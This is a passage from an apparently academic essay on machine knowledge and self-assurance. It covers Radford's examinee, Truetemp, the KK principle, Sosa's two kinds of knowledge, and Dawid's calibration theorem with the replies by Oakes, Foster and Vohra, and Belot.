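| | What it means for the mushroom program |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | It gives "death cap" a high probability, say 99% |
| Confidence in the method | It gives a high probability to the statement that its identifications are usually right |
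| Knowing that it knows | It knows that its identification of this mushroom is knowledge |
| Entitlement to confidence | Its evidence or its record supports the confidence it has |

A program can have any of the first three without the fourth, except that it can hardly know that it knows without some entitlement. Many programs give an answer a probability of 99% but have no estimate of how often they are right. A weather program could give rain a probability of 30% and be certain that this figure is correct, making it confident in its method but not in rain. A program can also have entitlement without confidence. If the maker of the mushroom program caps all its probabilities at 60%, the program will never be confident, however good its record.

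### Kim's argument for self-assurance

The self-assurance that Kim requires is confidence in the method. The argument for it is short.

1. To learn something is to acquire knowledge of it.
2. A machine that admits errors again and again, without end, has not acquired knowledge.
3. So a machine that learns must be assured that what it calculates is right most of the time.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. They rule out knowledge in a machine that keeps admitting errors, but a machine can avoid admitting errors without being assured of anything. AIFS ENS has no output that describes its own accuracy, so it neither admits errors nor expects to be right, and the same is true of Dretske's frog.

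Kim's formal definitions close this gap for one kind of machine. A machine "tolerates error" if it calculates a probability of α for an event but gives some positive probability to the statement that the true value is different. A machine that has a probability for every statement of this sort either tolerates error or is certain that it is right. The argument therefore works much better for an ideal machine that assigns such probabilities to all its own calculations. It doesn't show that a machine without them cannot learn.

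Kim and Kang put the requirement slightly differently, writing that a machine which learns must compute the function in a way that is both reliable and "doxastic", meaning that it involves belief. But requiring beliefs does not by itself justify requiring beliefs about those beliefs. A toddler can believe, and know, that the biscuits are in the cupboard before she has any opinion about how often she is right about such things.

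Even for the ideal machine, the requirement is stronger than it sounds, because by "most of the time" Kim means on all but a finite number of occasions in an endless series. A machine that gives each of its answers an independent 1% chance of being wrong is confident, in the ordinary sense, of being right most of the time. It is not self-assured in Kim's sense, because over an endless series it must expect infinitely many errors. If instead it gives its first answer a 1% chance of being wrong, its second a quarter of 1%, its third a ninth of 1%, and so on, it expects about 0.016 errors in the whole series. It can then be certain that its errors will eventually stop, although it is not certain of any single answer.

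Perhaps the premises support only a weaker conclusion, that to know something a learner must not keep doubting it. This is more plausible, but people sometimes keep doubting what they know. When a man goes back a third time to check that the stove is off, his wife may tell him he knows perfectly well that it is, and she seems to be right.

In other cases a person *ought* to doubt. Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, discusses a man who looks at a wall in normal light and believes that it is green. Later, a friend truthfully tells him that a filter on the lamp makes everything in the room look green. If he ignores this and stays sure, he is no longer justified, even if the wall is green. A program has the same fault if it stays certain after receiving a message that someone has put a filter over its camera. Self-assurance would then count against it, since we want a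 learner to doubt when it has reason to.

### The unconfident examinee

In 1966, the philosopher Colin Radford published the best-known example of someone who seems to know without being sure. Jean is certain that he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, he gets many right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth, though he feels that he is guessing. He is surprised to learn how well he has done and concludes that he does know some English history.

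Radford thought that Jean knew the date all along, even though he did not believe it. His reason was that Jean had learned the dates at some point and gave the right answers because he remembered them, not by luck. If Radford was right, a knower can lack confidence in both the answer and the method. Some philosophers replied that Jean did not really know the date. Others, including David Armstrong, replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory.

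Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, put a version of the case to people who were not philosophers. Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of the queen's death to a friend a few hours earlier. When the teacher announces that there is one minute left, she panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603" as a guess. Of thirty passers-by on a university campus who were asked whether Kate knew that the queen died in 1603, 87% said she did. Of another thirty who were asked whether she believed it, 37% said she did. Over five stories of this kind, the figures were 77% for knowledge and 41% for belief.

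Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that knowing is a capacity and believing is a tendency. *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* quotes Gilbert Ryle, who called "know" a verb for being able to get things right. Kate can produce the date, but she does not consistently act and feel like someone who accepts it.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, first checked the result by asking the same people whether Kate knew and whether she believed. Just over half answered that she knew and did not believe. But Rose and Schaffer think she did believe, in the sense that matters for knowledge. We know that 7 + 5 = 12 even when we are asleep, so knowledge cannot require conscious thought. It requires only that the information be available to the mind. Kate still had her belief when panic kept her from recalling it, just as a fragile glass is still fragile when careful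 packing keeps it from breaking.

They also offer a simple explanation of the survey results. If half the readers took "believe" to mean a conscious thought, that alone would reduce 87% to about 44%, not far from the 37% who said that Kate believed. When they reworded the question to bring out the other meaning, the answers fitted the traditional view that knowledge requires belief.

The dispute has continued. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four more studies and concludes that philosophers should not treat the traditional view as the default. *Belief through Thick and Thin* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, 2015) explains the puzzling survey results by distinguishing thin belief from thick belief.

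Rose and Schaffer's reply may save the belief condition, but it does less to support the view that a knower must be sure. One could say that Kate was still sure despite her panic, because she had been sure that morning and would be sure again once she calmed down. Jean is harder to explain this way, because he was not panicking and thought that he knew no English history, so he seems to have had no hidden confidence. Anyone who grants that Jean knew has to give up the requirement that a knower be sure.

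Such surveys need careful interpretation because people are more inclined to say that someone knows a thing when they themselves feel confident of it, as Spatan and Semenescu found in *Feeling of Certainty and the Shiftiness of Knowledge Utterances*. They take this to support a certainty condition, but they measured the certainty of the person judging, not the person judged. Readers of Kate's story were told that 1603 was the correct answer, so they were all sure of the date even though Kate was not. The same effect could lead people to credit a chatbot with knowledge of whatever they are already sure of.

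Suppose that a language model is in a position like Kate's. Its instructions tell it to answer at once, and it gives "1603" a probability of 20% and spreads the remaining 80% evenly over a hundred other years. Its best answer is 25 times as probable as any other, but by its own probabilities that answer is more likely wrong than right. We could only wait for Kate to calm down, but we can ask the model again, with its weights unchanged, and leave out the instruction to hurry. If "1603" now gets 95%, the model already had the information and the instruction masked it, much as panic masked Kate's. The case for saying that the model knew is then about as good as the case for saying that Kate did. If "1603" stays at 20% however we word the question, the model has something more like a hunch.

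### Norman and Mr Truetemp

BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, has the opposite problem. His belief that the President is in New York is true and comes from a reliable power, but he has no reason to trust it. Nothing in the story makes him unsure, and we can even suppose that he is certain, without evidence, that beliefs of this kind are nearly always right. This self-assured Norman seems to have *less* claim to knowledge than a Norman who wonders where the belief came from.

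Keith Lehrer described a similar case in 1990. A surgeon has put a small device into Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. It measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He has never asked himself why he thinks about the temperature so often, and he has never compared his thoughts with a thermometer. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer held that Truetemp does not know this, because he has no idea whether such thoughts are trustworthy.

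An externalist may answer that Truetemp is much like the rest of us. A small child knows that her bath is hot, even though she can't confirm that the nerves in her skin are reliable. However, the child has had many chances to learn that what feels hot can hurt her, while Truetemp has never checked his thoughts about temperature against anything. The comparison therefore weakens Lehrer's example but doesn't refute it.

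Engineers could build a machine version of Truetemp by connecting a thermometer to a language model so that the reading enters the model's hidden states without a label. When asked for the temperature, the model gives the right answer but has no information about where the number came from. Suppose the engineers then add a sentence to its instructions saying that the number comes from a sensor that was accurate to within one degree in 10,000 tests. The sensor and the answers stay the same, but the model now has something that could serve as a reason. People who think the added sentence could turn a correct answer into knowledge agree with Lehrer, at least about machines, and people who think it adds nothing are externalists.

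A machine version of the self-assured Norman is even easier to build. The lookup table that stores a correct "30%" for a town's chance of rain fails only the self-assurance condition. But a programmer can add a line that stores a probability of 1 that the table's entries are right. If a stored number can count as a belief, the table now meets all three of Kim's requirements, yet it knows no more about the rain than before.

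Kim could reply that a stored line is not real assurance, which has to come from the machine's own calculations with data. This is reasonable, but it changes the requirement. The machine must now have become sure in the right way, which is close to what Ayer called the right to be sure. Norman, Truetemp and the table all suggest that something like this right matters for knowledge, but they don't support the idea that being sure matters in itself.

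### Knowing that one knows

One might try to exclude the table by requiring the machine to *know* that it is right, not merely to be sure of it. Jaakko Hintikka argued in 1962 that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. Philosophers call this the KK principle because its formula in epistemic logic is "if Kφ, then KKφ".

The temperature sensor satisfies the principle because it has the same knowledge in every state with the same reading, and the extra levels of knowledge require no further computation. A machine that had to work out each level separately would never finish, because after working out that it knows something, it would have to work out that it knows that it knows it, and so on.

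Timothy Williamson argued that the principle fails wherever knowledge is inexact. His example is a man who judges the height of a distant tree, but the argument also works for a program that estimates the size of a crowd from a photograph. Suppose the photograph shows 600 people. The program knows there are more than 100, but it cannot tell any crowd from one with a single person more or fewer. If there were exactly 101 people, it would not know there were more than 100, because it could not rule out there being just 100. Suppose also that the program knows this about itself and draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows. Then it can reason as follows.

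1. There are more than 100 people, and by the KK principle the program knows that it knows this.
2. If there were exactly 101, it would not know that there were more than 100.
3. So there are not exactly 101, and there must be more than 101.

The program can now repeat the steps with 101 in place of 100. After 500 rounds it will have concluded that there are more than 600 people, which is false. Nobody can know something false, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Williamson rejected the KK principle.

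A simple model shows how someone could know without knowing that they know. Suppose the program knows a statement about the crowd only if the statement would be true of every crowd within 20 people of the actual number. To know that there are more than 500 people, it needs a crowd of at least 521. To know that it knows this, it must know it at every size within 20 of the actual one, which requires at least 541 people. If there are 530 people, the program knows that there are more than 500 but does not know that it knows. Each further level requires another 20 people, so the tenth would require 701.

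A defender of the KK principle could argue instead that the problem comes from the 500 rounds of reasoning. If the premises in each round carry a small risk of error, the risks add up. The drawback of this answer is that a person could know several things, correctly deduce something from them, and not know the result.

A better objection is that some machines do not need a margin. If a sensor accurate to exactly one degree reads 20 when the temperature is exactly 19, it knows that the temperature is at least 19, although the slightest drop would make this false. This is correct in the logical sense of "know", but real instruments rarely have such sharp limits. A sensor that can be wrong by one degree could probably be wrong by 1.01, and its belief would then be true only by luck. Machines that learn from examples have no sharp limit on their errors either, so Williamson's conclusion seems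 right for them, even if engineers can safely use the KK principle to reason about idealized systems.

Ordinary speakers also seem to think that people can know something without realizing it. Rose and Schaffer asked one group whether Kate *thought* that she knew the date and whether she thought that she believed it, and 52% answered no to both. (A defender of the principle could say that panic masked this belief as well.)

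Williamson's argument does not refute Kim's requirement, because a machine can be sure that it is right without knowing that it is. It does refute the stronger requirement that a knower must know that it knows, which would have excluded the table. Under that requirement, the program could know something about a crowd only where it had room for infinitely many margins.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

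Ernest Sosa avoids choosing between the two sides by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Animal knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to assess that belief competently. Sosa compares this with hunting, where someone who shoots well may still be a poor judge of which shots to attempt. We could credit Norman and Truetemp with animal knowledge and say their cases make us uneasy because they lack reflective knowledge.

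*Computing Machinery and Knowledge* (Anneborg, 2020) applies the distinction to a self-driving car that takes someone home from work. In Sosa's scheme, a competence consists of a skill, being in good shape to use it, and a suitable situation. The car learned its skill in training, its sensors can detect a flat tyre or an empty tank, and it can adapt to traffic and weather. It therefore gets home through competence. But a human driver can also ask whether it would be safer to walk in the current conditions, whereas the car will try to drive if its passenger tells it to. Anneborg concludes that machines have only the first kind of knowledge and suggests that they lack the second because they lack consciousness.

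The example does not establish this. Getting home is a matter of know-how, and it is not clear what proposition the car is supposed to know. Engineers could also give a car the accident record of its own model in fog and have it refuse to start when the risk exceeds a limit. Anneborg says that the car cannot reflect on its skill because it has nothing to compare it with, but the record would supply the missing data. Anyone who still insists that the car would only be calculating, not reflecting, would need an argument that competent assessment has to be conscious, and Anneborg only observes that people are conscious when they reflect.

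Anneborg also offers the option of calling the second kind "wisdom" and reserving "knowledge" for the first. Machines would then have knowledge, but whether they can judge their own answers would still be an open question.

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about language models for different reasons. Hila holds that only justification the thinker can reflect on produces knowledge. People have such justification when they understand their basis for judging something true. Where they lack that understanding, they must at least evaluate the reliability of their sources consistently, and within their own fields they have a duty to do so. According to Hila, language models reliably pass on information whose basis somebody else has already worked out. Hila worries mainly that users may stop trying to understand things if they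 can get correct answers without understanding.

The description fits a model that reports the capital of Austria. It fits less well when a model estimates a new patient's risk of kidney disease, since nobody has worked out the basis for that patient beforehand. But Hila has a stronger point in the requirement to evaluate sources. In Brink and colleagues' experiments, models sometimes relied on a misleading paragraph when the question called for memory, which a consistent judge of sources would not do. Researchers can measure this failing and perhaps reduce it, so it doesn't show that no language model could have reflective knowledge. The duty to try to understand is harder to apply to a program, because it is unclear what it would mean for a program to owe anyone that effort.

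Thalmann gives a more divided answer about an imaginary neural network. An internalist could credit it with something like knowledge if its probabilities were well calibrated and it could check them against evidence. But he thinks the competence belongs mainly to the whole practice of the people who train, test and correct the network. This seems fair for most present systems, since their makers hold the test results. It would be less clearly true of the car with its own accident record, because the car would do part of the checking itself.

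### Knowledge in degrees

All these views treat knowledge as something one either has or lacks. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu instead distinguish five levels of knowledge, so they need not set a single standard for how sure a knower must be. The strength of the argument determines how strongly someone may believe its conclusion, and the strength of the belief determines the level of knowledge, from "more likely than not" up to "certain".

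This scheme is attractive because it gives a machine no credit for certainty that its evidence does not support. But it does not help Jean or Truetemp, because Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also require a justification that the knower can express, and neither man can give one.

Ayer might not have objected to the levels. He compared deciding what counts as knowledge with awarding a degree. Once the examiners agree on a candidate's marks, he thought, it matters little where they draw the line between a pass and a fail. Yet the lowest level is far below what people ordinarily call knowledge. Suppose someone is about to roll a die and argues that it probably won't show a six, because five of the six faces have other numbers. She believes this as strongly as the argument allows, and the die shows a two. She had a true belief and a good argument for it, so by this standard she knew it would not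 be a six. Most people would say she knew only that a six was unlikely.

Low levels of knowledge also cause a problem when statements are combined. If a program gives each of two independent statements a probability of 60%, it can know each of them at the lowest level but cannot know both together, because the probability that both are true is only 36%. With a higher threshold, the problem still arises but takes more statements to appear. Thalmann mentions that Bayesian accounts typically count a belief as knowledge once its probability reaches a threshold that depends on the context. With a threshold of 99%, a program could know each of 69 independent statements, although it is more likely than not that at least one of them is false.

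Kim's approach avoids both difficulties by making the probability part of what the machine knows, not a measure of how sure it is. The woman with the die can be entirely sure that the chance of a six is one in six, and she can know this whatever the die shows. Likewise, a weather program has to be sure that 60% is the right probability of rain, not that it will rain. If it is sure that two independent events each have a probability of 60%, it can be equally sure that the probability of both is 36%.

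## What a forecaster must believe about its own accuracy

A weather program may be sure that 60% is the right probability of rain without having checked its own record. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must be certain, before its first forecast, that it will be well calibrated in the long run. It must be certain of this whatever the weather is actually like.

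### Dawid's theorem

A forecaster is coherent if no set of bets it considers fair is certain to lose it money. One that gives both rain and dry weather a probability of 60% is incoherent. It would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, so it would be certain to lose 20 cents. Dawid's forecaster is also Bayesian, which means it starts with one probability distribution, Π, over everything it might observe. Each day, it uses Π to calculate the probability of rain tomorrow, given everything it has observed so far, and that probability is its forecast.

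To check the forecaster, someone picks a test set of days, such as all Mondays, all days that follow a rainy day, or all days with a forecast of 30%. The choice of a day may depend only on information available the day before. (Otherwise the checker could pick only dry days, and nobody's forecasts would pass.) Let *p*ₖ be the share of the first *k* test days on which it rains, and let *f*ₖ be the average forecast for those days. If the test set never runs out, then

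Π(*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ → 0 as *k* → ∞) = 1.

The arrow means that the difference between the two numbers shrinks towards zero. For example, if the test set contains only the days with a forecast of 30%, *f*ₖ is always 0.3, and the forecaster is certain that it will rain on 30% of those days in the long run. The Π at the front is the forecaster's own probability. The formula does not include the true chance of rain.

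The proof treats the forecasts as a series of fair bets. Suppose that on a day with a 30% forecast, the forecaster wins 0.7 if it rains and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. By its own probabilities, its expected gain is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3, which is zero. Each later bet is also fair, whatever happened before, so the bets are uncorrelated. After *k* bets the total gain is *k*(*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ). The variance of a single bet is at most 1/4, so the variance of the total is at most *k*/4. The typical size of the total is therefore at most √*k*/2, and the typical difference between *p*ₖ and *f*ₖ is at most 1/(2√*k*), which goes to zero.

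By the same calculation, the forecaster can give a probability of at most 2.5% to a gap of ten percentage points or more between the frequency of rain and its average forecast over the next 1,000 days. Dawid's full proof uses a theorem about martingales, the mathematical name for fair games of this kind, to show that the gap tends to zero.

The argument uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, so it applies to absurd forecasters too. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent but will probably be wrong within days.

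Dawid's theorem also applies to any program that turns the weather record so far into a definite probability for tomorrow, because multiplying successive probabilities gives a coherent distribution over whole sequences of weather. For example, the forecasts of the lookup table that stores "30%" for a town's chance of rain imply that the days are independent and that each has a 30% chance of rain. On that assumption, it is certain to rain on 30% of days in the long run. Kim uses the theorem to define what it is for a machine to be self-assured of its calibration. If we count the probabilities that follow from the table's forecasts as its own, the table is self-assured in this sense without the extra line of code.

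### How a coherent forecaster learns

Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature and thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be above or below it. After 1,000 days, the maximum has been above the named temperature 800 times. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, these results are like independent tosses of a fair coin, so it can learn nothing from them about the next day's result. Dawid concludes that a coherent forecaster must completely discount the possibility that it is miscalibrated, however strong the evidence.

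A coherent forecaster can still learn from the weather. One of Dawid's example forecasters assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, and at the start it treats all values of that chance as equally plausible. After *r* rainy days out of *n*, it forecasts a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so three rainy days out of ten lead to a forecast of one third. If the proportion of rainy days approaches a limit, the forecasts approach the same limit and are well calibrated. But the forecaster also assumes that rain today makes no difference to rain tomorrow once the chance of rain is known, and no weather record can change that assumption.

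Dawid found this troubling because he accepted a version of what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that we should not give zero probability to something that could happen. Forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a sensible one would not give zero probability to being miscalibrated too. Kadane was less worried. He took the theorem to mean that he expects to learn everything that can be learned about tomorrow's rain, given infinite time, and did not find this unreasonable. He objected instead that nobody could write down such a Π, since doing so would require anticipating every future discovery in meteorology and how much each would matter. A program that uses only past weather avoids this difficulty because its code already fixes its response to every possible weather record.

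### Oakes's counterexample

Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent distribution could use its own record to stay calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can. He let the true chance of rain depend on the forecast *x*, making it *x* + 1/2 when *x* is at most 1/2 and 1 − *x* otherwise.

| Forecast | True chance of rain |
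|---|---|
| 20% | 70% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% |

No forecast is right, because the first formula always gives 50 percentage points more than the forecast, and the second would match the forecast only at exactly 50%, where the first applies instead. A forecaster that gave a 30% chance of rain would find that it rained on 80% of those days. If it then raised its forecast to 80%, it would find rain on only 20% of days. If it kept correcting itself, its forecast would go to 20%, then 70%, then back to 30%.

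The example relies on a sudden jump, since the true chance is 100% when the forecast is 50% but 49% when the forecast is 51%. If the chance changed smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast would be right. Weather does not respond to forecasts, so we learn little about ordinary rain from the example, although depositors may respond to a forecast that their bank will fail. The example does refute the claim that a forecaster could be calibrated in every possible world. Dawid's theorem still holds, because a coherent forecaster in Oakes's world is certain that it will be calibrated, even though its forecasts are wrong every day.

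An even simpler strategy works against any forecaster. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot, who credits the general result to both Oakes and Dawid, describes a world in which it snows if and only if the forecast probability of snow is below 50%. Belot calls a forecaster "high-low calibrated" if its average forecast matches the frequency of snow both on days with forecasts below 50% and on days with forecasts of 50% or more.

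### Dawid's response

Dawid had already explained in 1982 what to do about a forecaster that is certain of its calibration and turns out to be wrong. He saw no difficulty if the forecaster is a statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. People use such a system only as long as it seems to work, and they modify it or throw it away when its predictions clearly conflict with the facts. He thought a human forecaster should be equally tentative about Π, and should correct or replace it if it gives miscalibration a probability of zero and miscalibration seems to occur.

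This advice is sensible but incoherent in the technical sense. Π already specifies the forecaster's response to every possible record, including a bad one, so replacing Π means abandoning that response. Dawid accepted this and admitted that the incoherent procedure was not guaranteed to do better than a coherent one.

Kadane asked what finite record should persuade a forecaster to stop trusting Π, since no finite record contradicts a claim about the infinite long run. Dawid proposed choosing in advance a test that the forecasts have a probability close to zero of failing under Π, and distrusting Π if they fail it. For example, a gap of ten points over 1,000 days could count as failure. Dawid knew of no clear principles for choosing the test, and compared the procedure to ordinary significance testing.

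The response works well for machines, but only because the doubt comes from outside Π. The engineer who checks the diagnosis program considers it fallible, while the program itself assigns probability zero to long-run miscalibration.

### When rain and dry days alternate

A forecaster can be calibrated and know very little, like the one who ignored the wind in the seaside town. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) imagine a starker case in which dry and rainy days alternate forever. The table compares the average logarithmic scores of three forecasters in that case.

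| Forecast on dry days | Forecast on rainy days | Calibrated? | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Yes | −0.69 |
| 0% | 100% | Yes | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | No | −0.11 |

Calibration does not rank forecasters by how much they know. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes rainy days from dry ones. The third always gives the actual outcome the higher probability and has a much better score, but it is miscalibrated, because it never rains on the days it gives a 10% chance of rain.

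Each check detects only some patterns. Checking odd and even days separately would expose the first forecaster, since it never rains on odd days. But if the pattern is two dry days followed by two rainy ones, half of the odd days and half of the even days are rainy, so a constant 50% forecast passes both checks. Checking the days that follow two dry ones would expose that forecast, because it always rains on those days.

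Dawid's learning forecaster does no better than the constant one. If the first day is dry, its forecasts are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, which approach 50%. It forecasts exactly 50% before every dry day and less before every rainy one. Belot's strategy for defeating a forecaster also makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, but it requires an opponent who reads the forecasts. Here the weather only has to follow a pattern that the forecaster has ruled out.

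One response is to require calibration on many more test sets. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet his criterion must agree in the long run. He proposed treating the values they agree on as objective probabilities, relative to the information the forecasters use. In the alternating town, a forecaster that passes the check on odd days has to give rain a probability close to zero on nearly all of them, so it must have picked up the pattern. Passing enough checks is therefore much better evidence of knowledge than passing the simple one.

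### A forecaster that knows no meteorology

A 1998 result by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra makes simple calibration look even less impressive. According to *Asymptotic Calibration*, a forecaster that can't randomise its forecasts will always be miscalibrated for some sequence of weather, but one that can randomise can be calibrated, almost surely, for every sequence, without knowing anything about how the weather works.

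Foster and Vohra prove a version of this using a game between a forecaster and Nature. The forecaster chooses from a fixed list of forecasts, such as 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and tries to keep its calibration error small. If it knows the probabilities with which Nature chooses each day's weather, it can do this by rounding the chance of rain to the nearest forecast on the list. The minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that the forecaster has a single randomised strategy that keeps the error small whatever strategy Nature uses, even if the forecaster doesn't know that strategy.

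A simpler procedure shows why randomising helps. Suppose the allowed forecasts are ten percentage points apart, and it has rained on six too many of the days given 40% and six too few of the days given 50%. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50% for tomorrow. If it rains, the first imbalance grows by 0.6 or the second shrinks by 0.5, depending on the coin. If it stays dry, the first shrinks by 0.4 or the second grows by 0.5. The total imbalance grows by 0.05 on average in either case, so Nature gains nothing by choosing one kind of weather over the other. With steps of one point, the average growth is only 0.005.

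Such a neighbouring pair exists unless some forecast on the list is already exactly balanced, because it can't rain too rarely on days given 0% or too often on days given 100%. If the two imbalances are unequal, the forecaster has to weight the coin towards the forecast with the smaller imbalance. The forecaster uses only a record of its own errors, without pressure readings or a theory of clouds.

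The result holds only if the weather doesn't depend on how the forecaster's coin lands. Belot points out that randomising makes no difference if the weather can depend on the forecast actually announced. Real weather can't respond to a coin toss, so the result holds for weather.

Álvaro Sandroni proved a more general result, which Foster and Vohra explain. Suppose a test must pass or fail a forecaster after a fixed number of days, using only the forecasts and the weather. Suppose also that anyone who announces the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also have a 95% chance of passing. A one-day test would have to pass nearly everyone, and lengthening the test does not solve the problem.

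The result concerns what a forecaster could achieve if it were designed to pass the test. Most weather programs are not designed that way. If we know how a program computes its forecasts, a good record can still be strong evidence that it has found real regularities, but the record alone is not always enough.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecaster fails to be high-low calibrated for uncountably many weather sequences. Some sequences make every computable forecaster fail. Dawid replied that these sequences must still be sparse in some sense, because any computable Bayesian forecaster assigns the set of them probability zero. But he was measuring how rare the failures are with the probabilities of the forecasters that fail.

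Belot used a different standard, from topology, which can be explained as another game. Two players take turns extending a weather record, each adding as many days as they like. On each turn, the second player adds a snowy day whenever the forecast is below 50% and a snowless day otherwise, until the average error on either the low-forecast or the high-forecast days is at least 25 points. The second player can do this on every turn, whatever the first player does, so the forecaster never becomes calibrated. Mathematicians call a property of sequences typical if the second player can always force it, so in this sense failure to become calibrated is typical for every forecaster.

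In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), also from 2013, Belot made a similar charge about learning whether a hypothesis is true. One such hypothesis is that from some day on it will never rain again. Suppose a learner is open-minded enough that a long drought would raise its probability for this above one half and enough rain would lower it below one half again, however often this had happened before. Drought and rain could then alternate so that the probability crosses one half forever. The hypothesis would be false, because it keeps raining, but the learner would never settle on that answer. Belot showed that open-minded learners fail in this way for typical sequences. Yet a standard theorem implies that they must be certain they will converge to the truth, so he objected that Bayesianism makes a kind of arrogance compulsory.

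Adam Elga's *Bayesian Humility* (2016), a reply to *Bayesian Orgulity*, questions the convergence theorem's assumption of countable additivity. This rule says that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Elga pointed out that Bayesians who accept the rule only for finite lists can doubt that they will reach the truth. This is a good reply to the charge about hypotheses, but it doesn't remove the confidence in calibration. Dawid believed that dropping countable additivity would not change his general conclusion. The calculation for 1,000 days supports him, since it needs only finite sums, so a forecaster that accepts Elga's proposal must still be at least 97.5% sure of staying within ten points.

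Simon Huttegger argued in 2015 that most of the worry disappears if we interpret convergence as a claim about a large but finite number of observations. That makes the claim more modest, but a forecaster's confidence in its own calibration remains high over finite periods too, and still does not depend on what the world is like. Brian Weatherson, also in 2015, thought Belot's argument was sound against Bayesians who have exact probabilities, and recommended using a range of probabilities instead.

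Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), object to the topological standard itself. The second player in Belot's game could also add rainy days until it had rained on 99% of all days so far, then dry days until that share fell below 1%, and repeat this forever. In typical sequences, therefore, the frequency of rain swings between extremes and never settles. A learner that took "typical" to mean "almost certain" would have to be nearly sure, before seeing any data, that the frequency would never settle, which is not modest. They suggest that modesty should instead mean responding to shared evidence in a way that helps settle disagreements.

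*Pride and Probability* (2024) is right that typical does not mean likely. It also shows that the extent of the problem depends on the question. For several natural classes of question, reaching the truth is typical, but every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it is not. Neither point fully answers Belot. His charge of arrogance rests on the learner having to be certain of success before it has any evidence about which kind of world it is in, and this is so however common or rare the failures are.

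### What assurance is worth as evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A coherent forecaster gives a probability of 1 to its own long-run calibration whether or not it knows the chances of rain, so this confidence is no evidence that it knows them. In the alternating town, for example, the forecaster that always says 50% and the one that is right every day are equally sure of their own calibration.

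*Deceptive Credences* (2020) describes learners that, as they get more data, approach certainty about some false statements just as they do about true ones, and cannot tell the two cases apart.

A coherent forecaster, in Dawid's sense, cannot doubt its own long-run calibration. If a machine has such doubts, its probabilities are inconsistent with one another, though it might still forecast better than a coherent rival.

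A coherent machine can, however, doubt any one of its models, and that doubt is informative. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two models. In one, dry and rainy days alternate, starting with a dry day. In the other, each day has an independent 50% chance of rain. After ten days of perfect alternation, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first model, because the second gives that record a probability of only 1 in 1,024. A single break in the pattern would have reduced the first model's probability to zero. The machine's confidence in alternation is therefore evidence that it has detected a pattern, although it cannot discover that both models are wrong.

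## When a machine can learn true probabilities

A coherent forecaster is certain of its own calibration whatever the weather, so its certainty cannot show that it knows the chance of rain. Kim therefore requires a machine that has learned a true probability to be right about it as well as certain, and derives from this that a machine can learn a true probability if and only if it can directly observe that probability. Roughly, the machine must be able to get the probability by counting a whole population instead of estimating it from a sample.

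### Learning as successful computation

Kim's machine is any device that can follow explicit instructions for calculating a function, with unlimited time and storage. The machine learns a function when it succeeds in calculating it, possibly after processing an infinite amount of data. These generous terms make a negative result stronger, because if this machine can't learn something, no real computer can, whatever its method.

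Kim's Success Criterion requires that what the machine calculates be true most of the time and that the machine be assured of this. When the target is a probability, the machine's forecast must exactly equal the true probability.

The probability of rain tomorrow depends on which facts one takes into account, and Kim takes all of them into account. Let *B*ₜ be the set of all facts up to day *t*, whether or not anyone knows them, and let *A*ₜ₊₁ be rain on the next day. The machine has to match *P*(*A*ₜ₊₁ | *B*ₜ), the true probability of rain given all those facts. Kim includes unknown facts because a probability based only on known facts would vary with what each person knows. The facts must also be real. If gravity on Mars made a coin as likely to land on its edge as on either face, heads would have a probability of one third there, but this is not the true probability if Mars has no such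 gravity.

### A machine that always forecasts 30%

Suppose a machine gives rain a probability of α on each of an endless series of days, and let *p*ₖ be the share of the first *k* of those days that are rainy. Kim distinguishes two claims about the machine's calibration.

- The machine is *self-assured* of its calibration if Π(*p*ₖ → α) = 1.
- Its calibration is *truly guaranteed* if *P*(*p*ₖ → α) = 1.

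Π is the machine's own probability, and by Dawid's theorem every coherent forecaster meets the first condition. The second uses the true probability, so it depends on the world. (Kim also claims that Oakes's counterexample defeats Dawid's theorem, but a coherent machine simply has to give a world like Oakes's a probability of zero.)

A machine forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day and treats the days as independent. In one possible world, the true chance is 50% for the first nine days and 30% from day 10 on. In another, it alternates forever between 30% on odd days and 70% on even days.

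| | Settled world | Alternating world |
|---|---|---|
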